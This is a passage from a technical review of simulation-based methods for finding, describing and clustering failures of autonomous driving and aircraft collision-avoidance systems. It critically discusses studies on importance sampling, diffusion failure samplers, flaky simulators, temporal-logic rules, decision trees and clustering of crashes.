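Suppose the current state leads to failure 1 per cent of the time, and a major speed-up has probability 0.001 and leads to failure 90 per cent of the time. The program chooses the speed-up with probability 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.01, or 9 per cent. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole run cancels every v except the first and the last. The program therefore generates a failing run x with probability p(x) divided by the total probability of failure, which is that run's share of all failures.

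Calculating v is difficult. The researchers used *dynamic programming*, which starts from the failures and works backwards. They reduced each vehicle to 900 possible states, so two vehicles have 810,000 combinations and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. For the five-vehicle scene, they solved four two-vehicle problems, each pairing the car under test with one other vehicle, and trained a neural network to combine the answers. They also let only one of the other drivers deviate at each step, which excludes any failure that requires two drivers to deviate at the same moment.

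| Method | Two vehicles: runs that fail | Two vehicles: log-likelihood | Five vehicles: runs that fail | Five vehicles: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Uniform sampling | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards disturbances that caused failures in earlier rounds. The log-likelihoods for two vehicles appear to be averages per step, because a uniform choice among the seven options gives −5.27 on average. If so, a ten-step failure found by dynamic programming has a total log-likelihood of about −6.6. A run with a single disturbance has a total of −4.8 or −7.1, depending on the type of disturbance, so the failures found by dynamic programming contain roughly one disturbance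 each, far fewer than those from uniform sampling. With discrete disturbances, a tester can therefore sample many failures that each contain few disturbances.

Sensor errors that vary continuously need a different method. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. The researchers first trained the model on ordinary sequences of disturbances. In each round, they used it to generate new sequences, measured in simulation how close each came to causing a failure, and retrained it on the more dangerous ones. After enough rounds, most of the sequences it generated caused failures.

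The researchers tested the diffusion model on five problems, including a car driving straight across a junction while another vehicle turns into its lane. Each run of the junction problem had four sensor errors at each of 24 steps, or 96 numbers. To learn what real failures looked like, they ran six million random simulations, of which about one in 5,000 failed. They then measured *coverage*, the share of real failures with a generated failure close by. The diffusion model had higher coverage than adaptive stress testing on every problem. On the largest, a system that stops an F-16 aircraft from hitting the ground, coverage was 0.98 for the diffusion model and 0.002 for adaptive stress testing, where a low figure is expected because the method looks for a single failure.

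### Whether varied failures are easier to read

Coverage measures whether the generated failures are as varied as the real ones, not whether a person can understand them. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate groups of failures by projecting the disturbance trajectories onto two dimensions. For a pendulum that a controller keeps upright, they found two groups that an engineer can understand at once, corresponding to a steady push to one side or the other. They also found two groups for a simulated moon lander, but no separate groups for the car at the junction. The junction failures may all belong to one mode, or the projection may have hidden the differences. Either way, an engineer with 1,000 of these failures has 1,000 lists of 96 numbers and no obvious way to group them.

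Software can use varied failures without anyone reading them. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses generated failures to help a car plan a collision-free path through a junction. It evaluates the failure generator by how often its runs end in collisions and how well they match the real failures.

The truck study by Warner and colleagues compares the two approaches on commercial software. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the position errors apply to that vehicle. The software had no collisions in 2,000 random simulations. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A simple driving model, by comparison, failed in 40.1 per cent of random simulations.

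Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, and the diffusion method in 3.1 per cent. These percentages measure how often each search produced a collision, not how safe the truck is. Each collision cost 2.3 cents in computing with adaptive stress testing and 52 cents with the diffusion method.

Adaptive stress testing needed less computation to find failures, but the failures were worse examples. They all followed a similar pattern, and their average log-probability was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method, so the search had stopped far short of the most probable failure. The errors were also misleading. A collision required the sensed position to shift left, but the search first pushed it right, which Warner and colleagues consider unnecessary. An engineer might well look for a sensor fault that explains both movements.

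Repetition did show that the failure did not depend on one exact starting position. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, the trained search still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance.

The diffusion method produced only nine collisions in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each one. Four required more than 7 metres per second squared, which was beyond the truck's ability, and they classed the other five as failures of the planner. This more varied set was also more probable and small enough to examine by hand, but an engineer still had to remove the four unavoidable collisions and find the cause of each remaining one from the raw errors.

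### Failures that do not recur

All of these searches assume that the same disturbances always produce the same run. Tree search depends on this directly, because it returns to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that led there. Engineers call a test *flaky* if it can pass on one run and fail on another without any change to the test or the software. In a flaky simulator, a trajectory has only some probability of causing a failure, so it no longer belongs clearly inside or outside the failure set.

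In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) tested whether repeated runs of the same scenario gave the same results in two open-source simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. For CARLA, they divided 25 standard routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. The driving software was a trained neural network with fixed settings, so they attributed any differences between runs to the simulator. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 31.3 per cent of the scenarios. They found no such changes in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator.

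In one scenario, the car under test met a red car at a four-way junction, and different runs ended in four ways: the car passed safely, became stuck facing the red car, collided with it, or became stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. An engineer who saw only one of these runs could explain it convincingly and still be wrong about the software. In one run of another scenario, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier.

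The figure of 31.3 per cent can include scenarios that the car failed in every run. The researchers counted a scenario as potentially flaky if, for example, the car ran one red light in one run and two in another. The figure may also leave out some flaky scenarios, because ten runs can miss a rare change. If a scenario ends differently in one run out of 20, ten runs have only a 40 per cent chance of revealing it.

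*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports fewer flaky tests, between 1 and 5 per cent of test cases, depending on the definition of a failure. The experimenters removed them from their data, which is reasonable when training a program to choose tests, but a company cannot assume that flaky tests have been removed from its own results.

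A search can make the problem worse because it keeps the runs that crash. Suppose it tries 1,000 near misses once each, and small variations in the simulator turn each one into a crash 1 per cent of the time. The search returns about ten crashes that don't differ in any important way from the roughly 990 runs it discarded, and each has a 99 per cent chance of ending without a crash when an engineer repeats it.

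*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several sources of the variation: physics calculations, image rendering, and programs that run at the same time and may finish in a different order. *SensoDat* (2024), a data set of simulated driving tests, comes with the warning that a flaky test does not necessarily reveal a bug in the driving software, because the test code alone may cause the variation.

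Repeating each failed test several times can show whether the failure recurs, but it multiplies the number of simulations needed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore investigated whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer reruns. Repetition also cannot expose an error that a simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses several simulators instead of one. If a crash occurs in two independently built simulators, a defect in either one is a less likely explanation. A crash that occurs in only one may still be real, since the other may model the relevant sensor or road surface incorrectly.

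## Experiments that describe failures by logical rules

A search that returns a single run leaves the engineer to work out which parts of it matter. Some researchers instead search for a rule that describes many failing runs, such as "the oncoming driver signals a turn but drives straight on". An engineer can read such a rule in seconds, and a program can use it to generate more examples. Most runs that satisfy a good rule end in failure, and most failures satisfy the rule. Many rules meet only one of these conditions. Nearly every collision satisfies "the car is moving", but so do most safe runs. A rule that describes one crash step by step is satisfied only by runs that end in that crash, so it misses all other failures.

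### Searching for a formula instead of a run

Corso and Kochenderfer write each rule as a formula, φ, in signal temporal logic (STL). The formula describes the disturbances, and the search tries to

maximise the average of p(x) over runs that satisfy φ, subject to x ∈ E.

The program cannot check every run that satisfies a formula, so it draws N of them and simulates each one. A run that ends in failure scores its probability, p(x), any other run scores 0, and the formula's score is the average. This scoring favors formulas whose runs all fail, but no longer requires every run to fail. A formula whose runs fail half the time can outscore one whose runs always fail if its failures are more than twice as probable.

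The program builds its formulas from a *grammar*, a set of rules for forming valid expressions. This grammar has two main kinds of expression:

- A *series* is true or false at each time step. The simplest series compares a disturbance with a value, using ≤, ≥ or =. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ build longer series from shorter ones.
- A *statement* is true or false for the whole run. The program makes one by putting □ or ◇, with a time interval, in front of a series. It can then join statements with ∧ and ∨ or negate them with ¬.

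To create a formula, the program starts with an empty statement and fills each gap with a randomly chosen rule. It might choose □[time, time](series), replace "series" with "disturbance = value", and then fill in the times and the value to get □[0 s, 0.36 s](disturbance = major speed-up). A limit of ten levels keeps the formulas from growing too large.

The grammar measures time from the start of the run and allows only disturbances as variables. A formula can therefore refer to the first 0.36 seconds, but not to the moment when the car begins to turn or when the other driver is 10 metres away. An engineer who wants to know what the car was doing at the time still has to watch the run.

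The search uses *genetic programming*, which improves a population of formulas over many generations. Corso and Kochenderfer used 1,000 formulas and 30 generations. The program fills each place in the next generation by copying a high-scoring formula (probability 0.3), combining parts of two formulas (0.3), or replacing a random part of one formula (0.4). A replacement might turn a speed-up into a slowdown, or extend an interval from 0.36 to 0.72 seconds.

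### From a formula to test runs

To score a formula, the program needs runs that satisfy it. It could draw runs from p and discard the rest, but two major speed-ups in the first two steps occur only once in a million runs. The program therefore converts the formula into constraints on individual steps. It begins by requiring the whole formula to be true and works inwards, using these rules:

| Part of the formula | To make it true | To make it false |
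|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | Make both true | Make either one false |
| A ∨ B | Make either one true | Make both false |
| ¬A | Make A false | Make A true |
| □ over an interval | Make the series true at every step in it | Make the series false at one step in it |
| ◇ over an interval | Make the series true at one step in it | Make the series false at every step in it |

Where the table allows several options, the program picks one at random. It leaves everything else unconstrained, so that the runs stay as close to ordinary traffic as the formula permits.

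In the formula □[0 s, 0.36 s](signal ∨ major slowdown), "signal" means that the oncoming driver switches the turn signal on or off. The □ requires the part in parentheses to be true at each of the first two steps, and the ∨ means that one of the two alternatives is enough at each step. If the program randomly picks the signal for step 1 and the slowdown for step 2, the constraints are x₁ = signal and x₂ = major slowdown. The program draws all later steps from p. For the next run, it makes new random choices and may get two slowdowns instead.

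This shortcut can distort the probabilities. If the formula were "signal ∨ medium slowdown", the slowdown would be ten times as likely as the signal under p, so a program that gives the two alternatives equal chances would generate too many signals. In the formula above, both alternatives have probability 0.001, so the shortcut causes no distortion.

For continuous disturbances, the constraints become lower and upper limits. The program draws sensor errors from a Gaussian distribution cut off at those limits. It draws the pedestrian's correlated accelerations jointly, so a constraint at one step also affects the steps around it. If the formula uses an equals sign, the two limits coincide, which fixes the disturbance's value at that step.

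### The formulas for the left turn

Corso and Kochenderfer applied the method to the three left turns and two versions of the crosswalk described earlier. They compared it with importance sampling, which used a uniform distribution for the left turns and doubled the standard deviations at the crosswalk. The table gives the best formula for each left turn and the share of runs that ended in a collision.

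| Speed of oncoming car | Formula | In English | Failure rate with formula | Failure rate with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | □[0 s, 0.36 s] major speed-up | The oncoming driver accelerates hard in both of the first two steps. | 0.968 | 0.008 |
| 20 m/s | □[0 s, 0 s] signal | The oncoming driver switches the turn signal in the first step. | 0.994 | Printed as 9.20 |
| 29 m/s | □[0 s, 0.36 s] (signal ∨ major slowdown) | In each of the first two steps, the oncoming driver switches the signal or brakes hard. | 0.164 | 0.0018 |

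A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so 9.20 must be a misprint, and readers cannot check the claimed improvement for that situation. The figure of 0.008 is also rough, because it amounts to four crashes in the 500 trials the paper reports.

The comparison leaves out the simulated runs needed to find the formula. Over 30 generations, the search may score up to 30,000 formulas, each in at least one run. At a failure rate of 0.008, importance sampling would produce about 240 crashes in 30,000 runs. The formula is therefore worth finding only if the tester wants many more crashes of the same kind or values the description itself.

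The turn-signal formula is the most informative of the three because it describes a single event that people can picture and that almost always leads to a crash. The formula covers only the first step, so it doesn't show whether a signal half a second later would have the same effect.

With discrete disturbances, a formula also sets a minimum for the car's total probability of failure. This minimum is the probability that a run satisfies the formula, multiplied by the share of such runs that fail. Corso and Kochenderfer do not calculate it, but their figures allow it:

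- For the misleading signal, it is 0.001 × 0.994, or about one in 1,000.
- For the two speed-ups, it is 0.001² × 0.968, or about one in a million.
- For the signal or slowdown, it is 0.002² × 0.164, or about seven in ten million.

Under the model's assumed probabilities, an engineer should therefore attend to the misleading signal before the two speed-ups.

The formula for the fastest oncoming car predicts failure much less reliably. Satisfying it raises the failure rate about 90-fold, but only to 16.4 per cent. The formula allows four combinations of signals and slowdowns in the two steps. If the program tried them equally often and one of them always caused a crash, at least 25 per cent of the runs would fail. The actual rate is lower, so the crash must also depend on something the formula omits.

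The paper also reports a "likelihood" of 0.78 for crashes generated from the speed-up formula, against 0.11 for importance sampling. The figure of 0.78 matches the average probability of a single step. The two speed-ups add almost nothing to this average, and each of the other nine steps has an expected probability of 0.953, which gives 9 × 0.953 / 11 = 0.78. The probability of the whole eleven-step crash sequence is much lower, about eight in ten million, as calculated earlier.

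The average understates the formula's advantage. A typical crash from uniform sampling contains extra disturbances, which lower the probability of the whole run to about 10⁻²⁷. This is about 20 orders of magnitude lower than the probability of a typical crash generated from the formula.

### The formulas for the crosswalk

At the crosswalk, runs generated from the formulas always ended in a collision. Importance sampling caused one in 13 per cent of runs when sensor errors were small, and in 8 per cent when they were large. With small errors, the best formula was

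□(a₁ = 0.019 ∧ a₂ = −0.026),

where a₁ is the pedestrian's acceleration along the road and a₂ the acceleration across it, both in metres per second squared. In English: "At every step, the pedestrian accelerates by exactly 0.019 along the road and slows by exactly 0.026 in crossing it."

Over the three seconds before the collision, these accelerations shift the pedestrian's position by only about 9 centimetres along the road and 12 centimetres across it. Most people would say that the pedestrian simply kept walking. Corso and Kochenderfer attribute the collision to the prescribed acceleration, but they do not report what the car does when the acceleration is zero. Readers therefore cannot tell from the formula whether the car would still hit the pedestrian, which would be a serious weakness in an ordinary situation, or whether the failure depends on a difference of a few centimetres.

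With large sensor errors, the best formula was

□(a₁ = −0.32 ∧ a₂ = −0.27 ∧ e = 0.26),

where e is the error in the pedestrian's sensed speed across the road, in metres per second. The pedestrian steadily slows down while drifting along the road, and the sensors overstate their crossing speed by 0.26. This description is easier to picture, and Corso and Kochenderfer conclude that the error makes the car misjudge where the pedestrian is.

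Both formulas prescribe exact values for the whole run, so each describes little more than a single motion. A continuous quantity has zero probability of taking any one exact value, and the minimum failure probability calculated for the left turns is zero. A failure rate of 1.0 means only that this motion ends in a crash. The grammar also allows inequalities such as a₂ ≤ −0.2, which would describe a range of motions, but the search did not return one.

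The objective helps to explain why. The average score of a set of runs cannot exceed the highest score in the set, so a formula that describes only the best run always scores at least as well as a broader one that includes that run. The objective also favours narrower formulas in the left turn, where adding "and no disturbance after that" to the speed-up formula would raise its score from about 6.5 to 8.0 in ten million. The search happened to return the shorter formula, which is more useful to an engineer because it shows that the driver's later behaviour hardly matters.

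The crosswalk table also has a labelling problem. Its "log-likelihood" column contains small positive numbers, such as 0.0094 for the first formula and 5.2 × 10⁻³² for importance sampling, which look like plain probability densities. The first formula leaves four sensor errors free to vary, so a density that included them would change from run to run, but the table gives a spread of zero. The published figure probably leaves these errors out. If so, it may not be comparable with the figure for importance sampling.

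Corso and Kochenderfer list interpretability as one of their three measures of performance, but they judged it themselves by reading the formulas. Their judgement is reasonable for the turn signal but harder to accept for accelerations given to three decimal places. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether other people read STL formulas correctly. The method also returns only the best formula for each situation, so a second failure mode would remain undescribed. Corso and Kochenderfer leave better coverage to future work.

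### Learning rules from labelled runs

A tester who already has thousands of simulated runs can search them for rules instead of simulating new runs for every formula. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) did this for aircraft in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, using a *grammar-based decision tree*. Their program looks for rules that separate runs labelled as failures from runs labelled as safe.

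An ordinary decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one number with a threshold. This works badly for recordings, because the same event may occur at step 12 in one run and step 15 in another. Testing whether the speed was above 10 at step 12 would separate two runs that differ only in timing. A grammar-based tree can instead test whether the speed was above 10 at any point in the run.

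Lee and colleagues tested a grammar-based decision tree and an ordinary one on recordings of people signing eight words in Australian Sign Language while wearing sensor gloves. The grammar-based tree identified 98.7 per cent of the words correctly, and the ordinary tree 75.9 per cent. The researchers also compared the grammar-based tree's rules with videos of the signs. The first rule separated "same" and "different" from the other words by whether the left little finger was fully bent.

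To build a tree, the program searches for the formula that best divides the data into two groups. It then repeats the search within each group until every run in a group has the same label or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The search minimises

w₁ × I + w₂ × N.

Here I measures how mixed the labels are. A group in which a share f of the runs are failures contributes 2f(1 − f), which is 0 if all the labels match and 0.5 if they are evenly split. N is the number of parts in the formula, and the researchers choose the weights w₁ and w₂. Unlike the objectives of falsification and adaptive stress testing, this one explicitly penalises long descriptions.

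As printed, the formula for I adds the contributions of the two groups without weighting them by size. Suppose 10,000 runs include 863 failures. Splitting off a group of only two runs, both failures, gives I = 0.157. Splitting off 900 runs that include 800 of the failures gives 0.211, a worse score, although most engineers would find this split far more useful. Standard decision trees avoid this problem by giving larger groups more weight, and the researchers' program may have done the same.

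The program can also translate its formulas into English, because each rule of the grammar has a matching phrase. The sign for "eventually" becomes "at some point", and a variable becomes a phrase such as "pilot is responding". One translated formula reads "at some point, [advisory is active] and [pilot is responding]", where the brackets show which words belong together.

### Near mid-air collisions

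Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. Their data came from stress tests of a prototype in 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft. Of these, 863 were near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each encounter contained 77 measurements at each of 50 time steps, or 3,850 values. The measurements included the aircraft's movements, the pilots' commands and the system's instructions, so the rules could refer to the system's behaviour as well as to the disturbances.

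The tree classified 95.9 per cent of new encounters correctly, but a program that called every encounter safe would be right 91.4 per cent of the time. The other averages in the paper imply that the tree recognised about 84 per cent of the near collisions, and that about 27 per cent of the encounters it classed as near collisions were safe. An ordinary decision tree did worse on every measure.

Each question in the tree contained an average of 5.4 symbols, and an encounter passed through up to four questions. The full description of a group could therefore run to more than 20 symbols. One tree divided the encounters into 16 groups, of which six consisted mainly of near collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three of these:

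- The aircraft keep a safe difference in height until one of them suddenly climbs or descends towards the other, about five seconds before the near collision. The pilots need about five seconds to respond to an instruction, so no reasonable system could have prevented it. This group contained only two encounters.
- The aircraft cross in height early and seem to be moving apart, so the system gives no instruction. They then turn back towards each other.
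- One pilot receives an instruction, and the aircraft cross in height before the pilot reacts. The instruction now moves the aircraft closer together, and the system corrects it too late.

These groups give information that a list of 863 near collisions does not. The sudden manoeuvre is not a valid failure. The late correction shows the difficulty of choosing an instruction when two aircraft are at almost the same height. Lee and colleagues report that the ACAS X developers used the results.

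The researchers wrote the accounts above themselves, with the help of plots of the flights. The program's English would be closer to the sentence with brackets. An engineer may therefore need the same specialist knowledge to turn a group's formula into an explanation, although studying six groups takes much less time than studying 863 encounters.

### Trees that steer the search

The tree in the aircraft study could learn only from encounters that an earlier search had produced. *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) used a tree to choose where to search next. The study tested an automated emergency braking system, which detects pedestrians and applies the brakes. A test counted as critical if the system detected the pedestrian with more than 50 per cent certainty but the car hit them at over 30 kilometres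 per hour.

Nine values define each test. Four describe the surroundings: rain or snow, fog, the shape of the road, and visibility. The other five are the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates. The pedestrian walks in a straight line, so the rules don't need temporal logic.

The algorithm first simulates a varied set of tests and labels each one critical or not. It builds an ordinary decision tree from the labels and finds the branches in which more than half of the tests are critical. A genetic search then creates new tests only within those branches. After five rounds, the algorithm builds a new tree from all the tests so far and repeats the search.

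One early tree, built from 1,200 tests, had a single critical region, where the road curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres and the pedestrian moves at 7.2 kilometres per hour or more in a direction below 218.6 degrees. Of the 230 tests in this region, 69 per cent were critical. The region contained about 63 per cent of all critical tests, so the rule missed more than a third of them. A later tree, built from 3,367 tests, had three smaller regions in which 63, 71 and 83 per cent of the tests were critical. Together they contained about 72 per cent of all critical tests.

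Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran this algorithm and an ordinary genetic search 15 times each, with a limit of 24 hours per run. The tree-guided search found 731 distinct critical tests, and the ordinary search found 411. As the search continued, the average critical region shrank from 17.2 to 3.5 per cent of the space of possible tests. The share of critical tests that the trees classified correctly rose from 50 to 89 per cent.

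That last figure needs some caution because the researchers measured it on the same tests they used to build the trees. They limited the size of the trees to reduce overfitting, and say they use the trees for description rather than prediction. But an engineer who reads a region as a warning is using it to predict that similar tests will fail. The genetic search also deliberately creates dangerous tests, so the percentages within the regions are not failure rates on real roads. A region where 83 per cent of tests are critical may be much safer when the values occur as often as they do in normal driving.

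The researchers showed three regions to three senior engineers at IEE, the company that supplied the case study. One of the engineers had worked on the research. The engineers saw drawings of the road with the pedestrian's starting area marked, and they said the regions made sense. On a curved road, the pedestrian enters the camera's view late, which leaves little time to brake. The engineers suggested widening the camera's view and warning drivers to slow down.

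The most concrete benefit was the discovery of an error in the system's estimate of the time to collision. In early results, curved roads did not appear among the critical regions, which contradicted what the engineers knew about the camera. The researchers investigated and found that the error had made the program label some tests as safe although the car had hit the pedestrian. A list of individual crashes would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the mislabelled crashes would have been absent from it.

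### Rules for the effects of an update

Engineers who update driving software also need to know where the new version behaves differently from the old one. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of InterFuser, a driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator. The researchers made the second version by training the first on additional data.

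Their tests rely on *metamorphic relations*, which are rules for how the car's behaviour should change when the situation changes. For example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The program simulates a scene with and without the pedestrian and measures how far the car departs from the expected change. It does this for both the original and the retrained version, and searches for scenes in which their results differ most. In one test, the program added rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The original version stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. Because the same simulation can give different results each time it runs, the researchers repeated promising tests twice more and used the median.

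They then used *RuleFit*, an established algorithm, to describe when the versions differ. RuleFit builds many decision trees and turns their branches into rules such as "the car's speed is above 70 kilometres per hour and the weather is foggy". It predicts the difference between the versions as

b₀ + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₖrₖ,

plus similar terms for the original measurements. Each r is 1 if its rule holds and 0 if it does not, and each b is the amount that the rule adds to the prediction. A penalty on the size of the b values reduces most of them to zero, which removes those rules from the list. The researchers allowed at most 30 rules.

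Yousefizadeh and colleagues trained RuleFit and two less readable methods on 2,573 tests, of which 1,967 showed a difference between the versions.

| Method | Average prediction error | Rules or branches | Conditions in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.71 | 29 | 2.1 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 1,010 | 3.9 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.67 | 2,010 | 4.1 |

A person can read 29 short rules but not 2,010 branches, and the shorter list increases the error by only about 6 per cent. All three errors are large, however, so the model that RuleFit makes readable explains the differences only partly. The researchers' own search found tests with an average difference of 1.55, and a typical prediction error of 0.71 is almost half of that.

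The researchers also report that every test that showed a difference matched at least one rule. This is a weak requirement, because a single rule that was true of every scene would meet it without explaining anything.

The rules were not readable in their original form. One condition was "follow_up_walker_left_yaw_max_sin > 0.4", which means that at least one pedestrian ahead on the left is moving to the right. The researchers translated each condition by a fixed procedure and then rephrased the result by hand. Four industry experts rated ten of the translated rules, which averaged 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in choosing what to test next. The experts saw polished sentences with example videos, and an engineer who runs the program without this extra work would see something harder to read. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports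 a first reaction from practitioners at a car company, who thought the method could help them check new versions of their software.

The rules show only which conditions tend to occur together with a difference, although Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe this step as root cause analysis. According to one rule shown to the experts, the updated version does moderately better when vehicles on the left travel at fairly similar speeds and stationary obstacles lie ahead or to the right. The rule covers 5.74 per cent of the differences, but it doesn't explain why the speed of vehicles on the left should matter. The search may have produced many scenes in which similar speeds coincided with something else that the retraining had improved. An engineer could check this by rerunning the same scenes with only those speeds changed.

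## Experiments that group similar failures

In *clustering*, a program measures how alike the failures are and groups similar ones, so that an engineer can study a dozen groups instead of hundreds of crashes. Clustering needs only the failures, whereas the decision trees in the aircraft study also needed safe runs because their rules had to separate the two.

### How clustering works

The researcher first chooses *features*, the properties that describe each failure, such as the speeds of the cars before a collision. A formula then turns the features of any two failures into a distance, which is small if the failures are alike. An algorithm groups the failures by distance, and the researcher picks one or more failures to represent each group. A common choice is the *medoid*, the member with the smallest average distance to the others.

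The choice of features can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose that a search returns these three collisions:

| Collision | What happened | Gap one second earlier | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Another car cut in and braked | 6 m | 6 m/s |
| B | Another car cut in and braked | 12 m | 12 m/s |
| C | The car under test changed lanes and hit the car ahead | 7 m | 7 m/s |

If the features are the two numbers, A lies 1.4 units from C and 8.5 from B, so A and C belong together. If the features are the events, A and B are identical and C is different. An engineer working on emergency braking may prefer the first grouping, while one working on lane changes needs the second. The units also matter, because writing the closing speed in kilometres per hour would make it count 3.6 times as much. Researchers therefore often scale the features to a common range first.

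### Discarding crashes that the other driver forced

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested two neural networks that drive a car on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator. There was one other vehicle on the road, and at each step the test program made it speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. The program first learned to cause collisions by reinforcement learning. A genetic search then replayed its successful manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, which produced 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone.

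A crash is valid here if the other vehicle left the car under test enough room to react. Three STL rules identify the invalid ones. If T is the moment of the collision, the program discards a crash when any of these is true:

- ◇[0, T] (the other vehicle cuts in ∧ the distance is unsafe)
- ◇[0, T] (the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane ∧ it brakes ∧ the distance is unsafe)
- ◇[0, T] (the car under test is ahead in the same lane ∧ the other vehicle accelerates)

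The rules cover four situations from ISO 34502, a standard that defines 24 critical highway scenarios. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated them on 50 runs they had labelled by hand. As printed, the rules can also discard crashes for an irrelevant reason, because ◇ covers the whole run. If the other vehicle accelerates behind the car under test early in the run, the third rule rejects any later collision, including one the car under test causes.

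For two vehicles in the same lane, the safe distance resembles the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula given earlier. It leaves out any acceleration during the response time and adds a minimum gap, d₀. With the same symbols as before, it is

d = v₁ρ + v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B) + d₀.

The researchers set both braking values to 5 metres per second squared, the response time to 0.2 seconds and the minimum gap to 5 metres. The safe distance is then 10 metres if both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second, and 32.5 metres if the one in front travels at only 20.

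Ten metres is very little at that speed, since the car covers it in 0.4 seconds. A response time of one second would raise the safe distance to 30 metres. The researchers chose 0.2 seconds because they found a figure of about 0.1 seconds for self-driving cars in a market research article. The failures they count as valid may therefore include cut-ins that most human drivers would call reckless. A second formula gives the safe sideways distance for vehicles in different lanes, but the printed version probably contains a misprint, because it adds a distance to a deceleration.

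### From crashes to patterns

The program then removes near-duplicate crashes. It describes each crash with 24 numbers, which give the relative position and speed of the two vehicles over the last eight steps. When crashes have very similar numbers, it keeps only one of them. About 200 crashes remained for each driving network.

Humeniuk and colleagues did not use these 24 numbers for the grouping, because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions could look unrelated. Instead, further STL rules translate each step of a run into a code:

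| Code | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the events below |
| 1, 2, 3 | The car under test moves sideways into the other vehicle, cuts in ahead of it, or leaves the lane ahead of it |
| 4, 5, 6 | The other vehicle moves sideways into the car under test, leaves the lane ahead of it, or cuts in ahead of it |
| 7, 8 | The other vehicle slows down ahead, in the same lane or in a different one |
| 999 | Collision |

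If two events happen in the same step, the program adds their codes. The sum can be confusing, because 1 plus 7 gives 8, which already has another meaning.

The distance between two runs is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The first sequence below comes from the paper, and the other three are variations on it.

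| What happened | Sequence | Distance from the first |
|---|---|---|
| The other vehicle cuts in, then slows down for two steps | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 0 |
| The same, but it cuts in one step earlier | 0 0 6 0 0 0 7 7 999 | 2 |
| The same, but it slows down for five steps | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 7 7 7 999 | 3 |
| The car under test moves sideways into the other vehicle | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 999 | 3 |

Most people would call the first three sequences the same kind of crash, but by this measure the third is as far from the first as the sideways collision is. Although the codes have names that people understand, the distance still counts time steps.

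The program then builds a *nearest-neighbour graph* by linking each run to the k runs most similar to it. Each link has the weight 1/(1 + distance), so closer runs have stronger links. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into groups with many strong links inside them and few between them. It maximises *modularity*, the share of link weight that falls inside the groups minus the share that would fall there by chance. For example, if six runs form two triangles joined by a single link, six of the seven links lie inside the triangles. The share expected by chance is one half, so the modularity is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six runs in one group gives 0, so the algorithm chooses the two triangles.

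Leiden assigns every run to a group. Humeniuk and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some other algorithms leave many outliers for people to inspect. But a crash unlike any other also ends up in a group, where an engineer who watches only a few examples may never see it. The researchers chose k using about 100 runs that they had sorted by hand into seven groups, so the results partly reflect their idea of which crashes are alike.

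The roughly 200 crashes formed about 12 groups for each driving network. The researchers watched videos from representative groups and described five patterns:

- The car under test changes lanes without enough room and hits the vehicle beside it.
- It fails to brake when the vehicle ahead slows down.
- It cuts in so closely that the vehicle behind runs into it.
- It copies the other vehicle's lane change and collides with it.
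- It first adjusts its position to avoid the other vehicle, then changes lanes into it. Only one of the two networks did this.

Several of the 12 groups therefore probably fit the same description. The researchers concluded from the videos that the crashes were valid and that unsafe decisions by the car under test caused them. Both networks received the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles, so perception errors were impossible. In a complete car, "it fails to brake" could also mean that the perception module missed the vehicle ahead.

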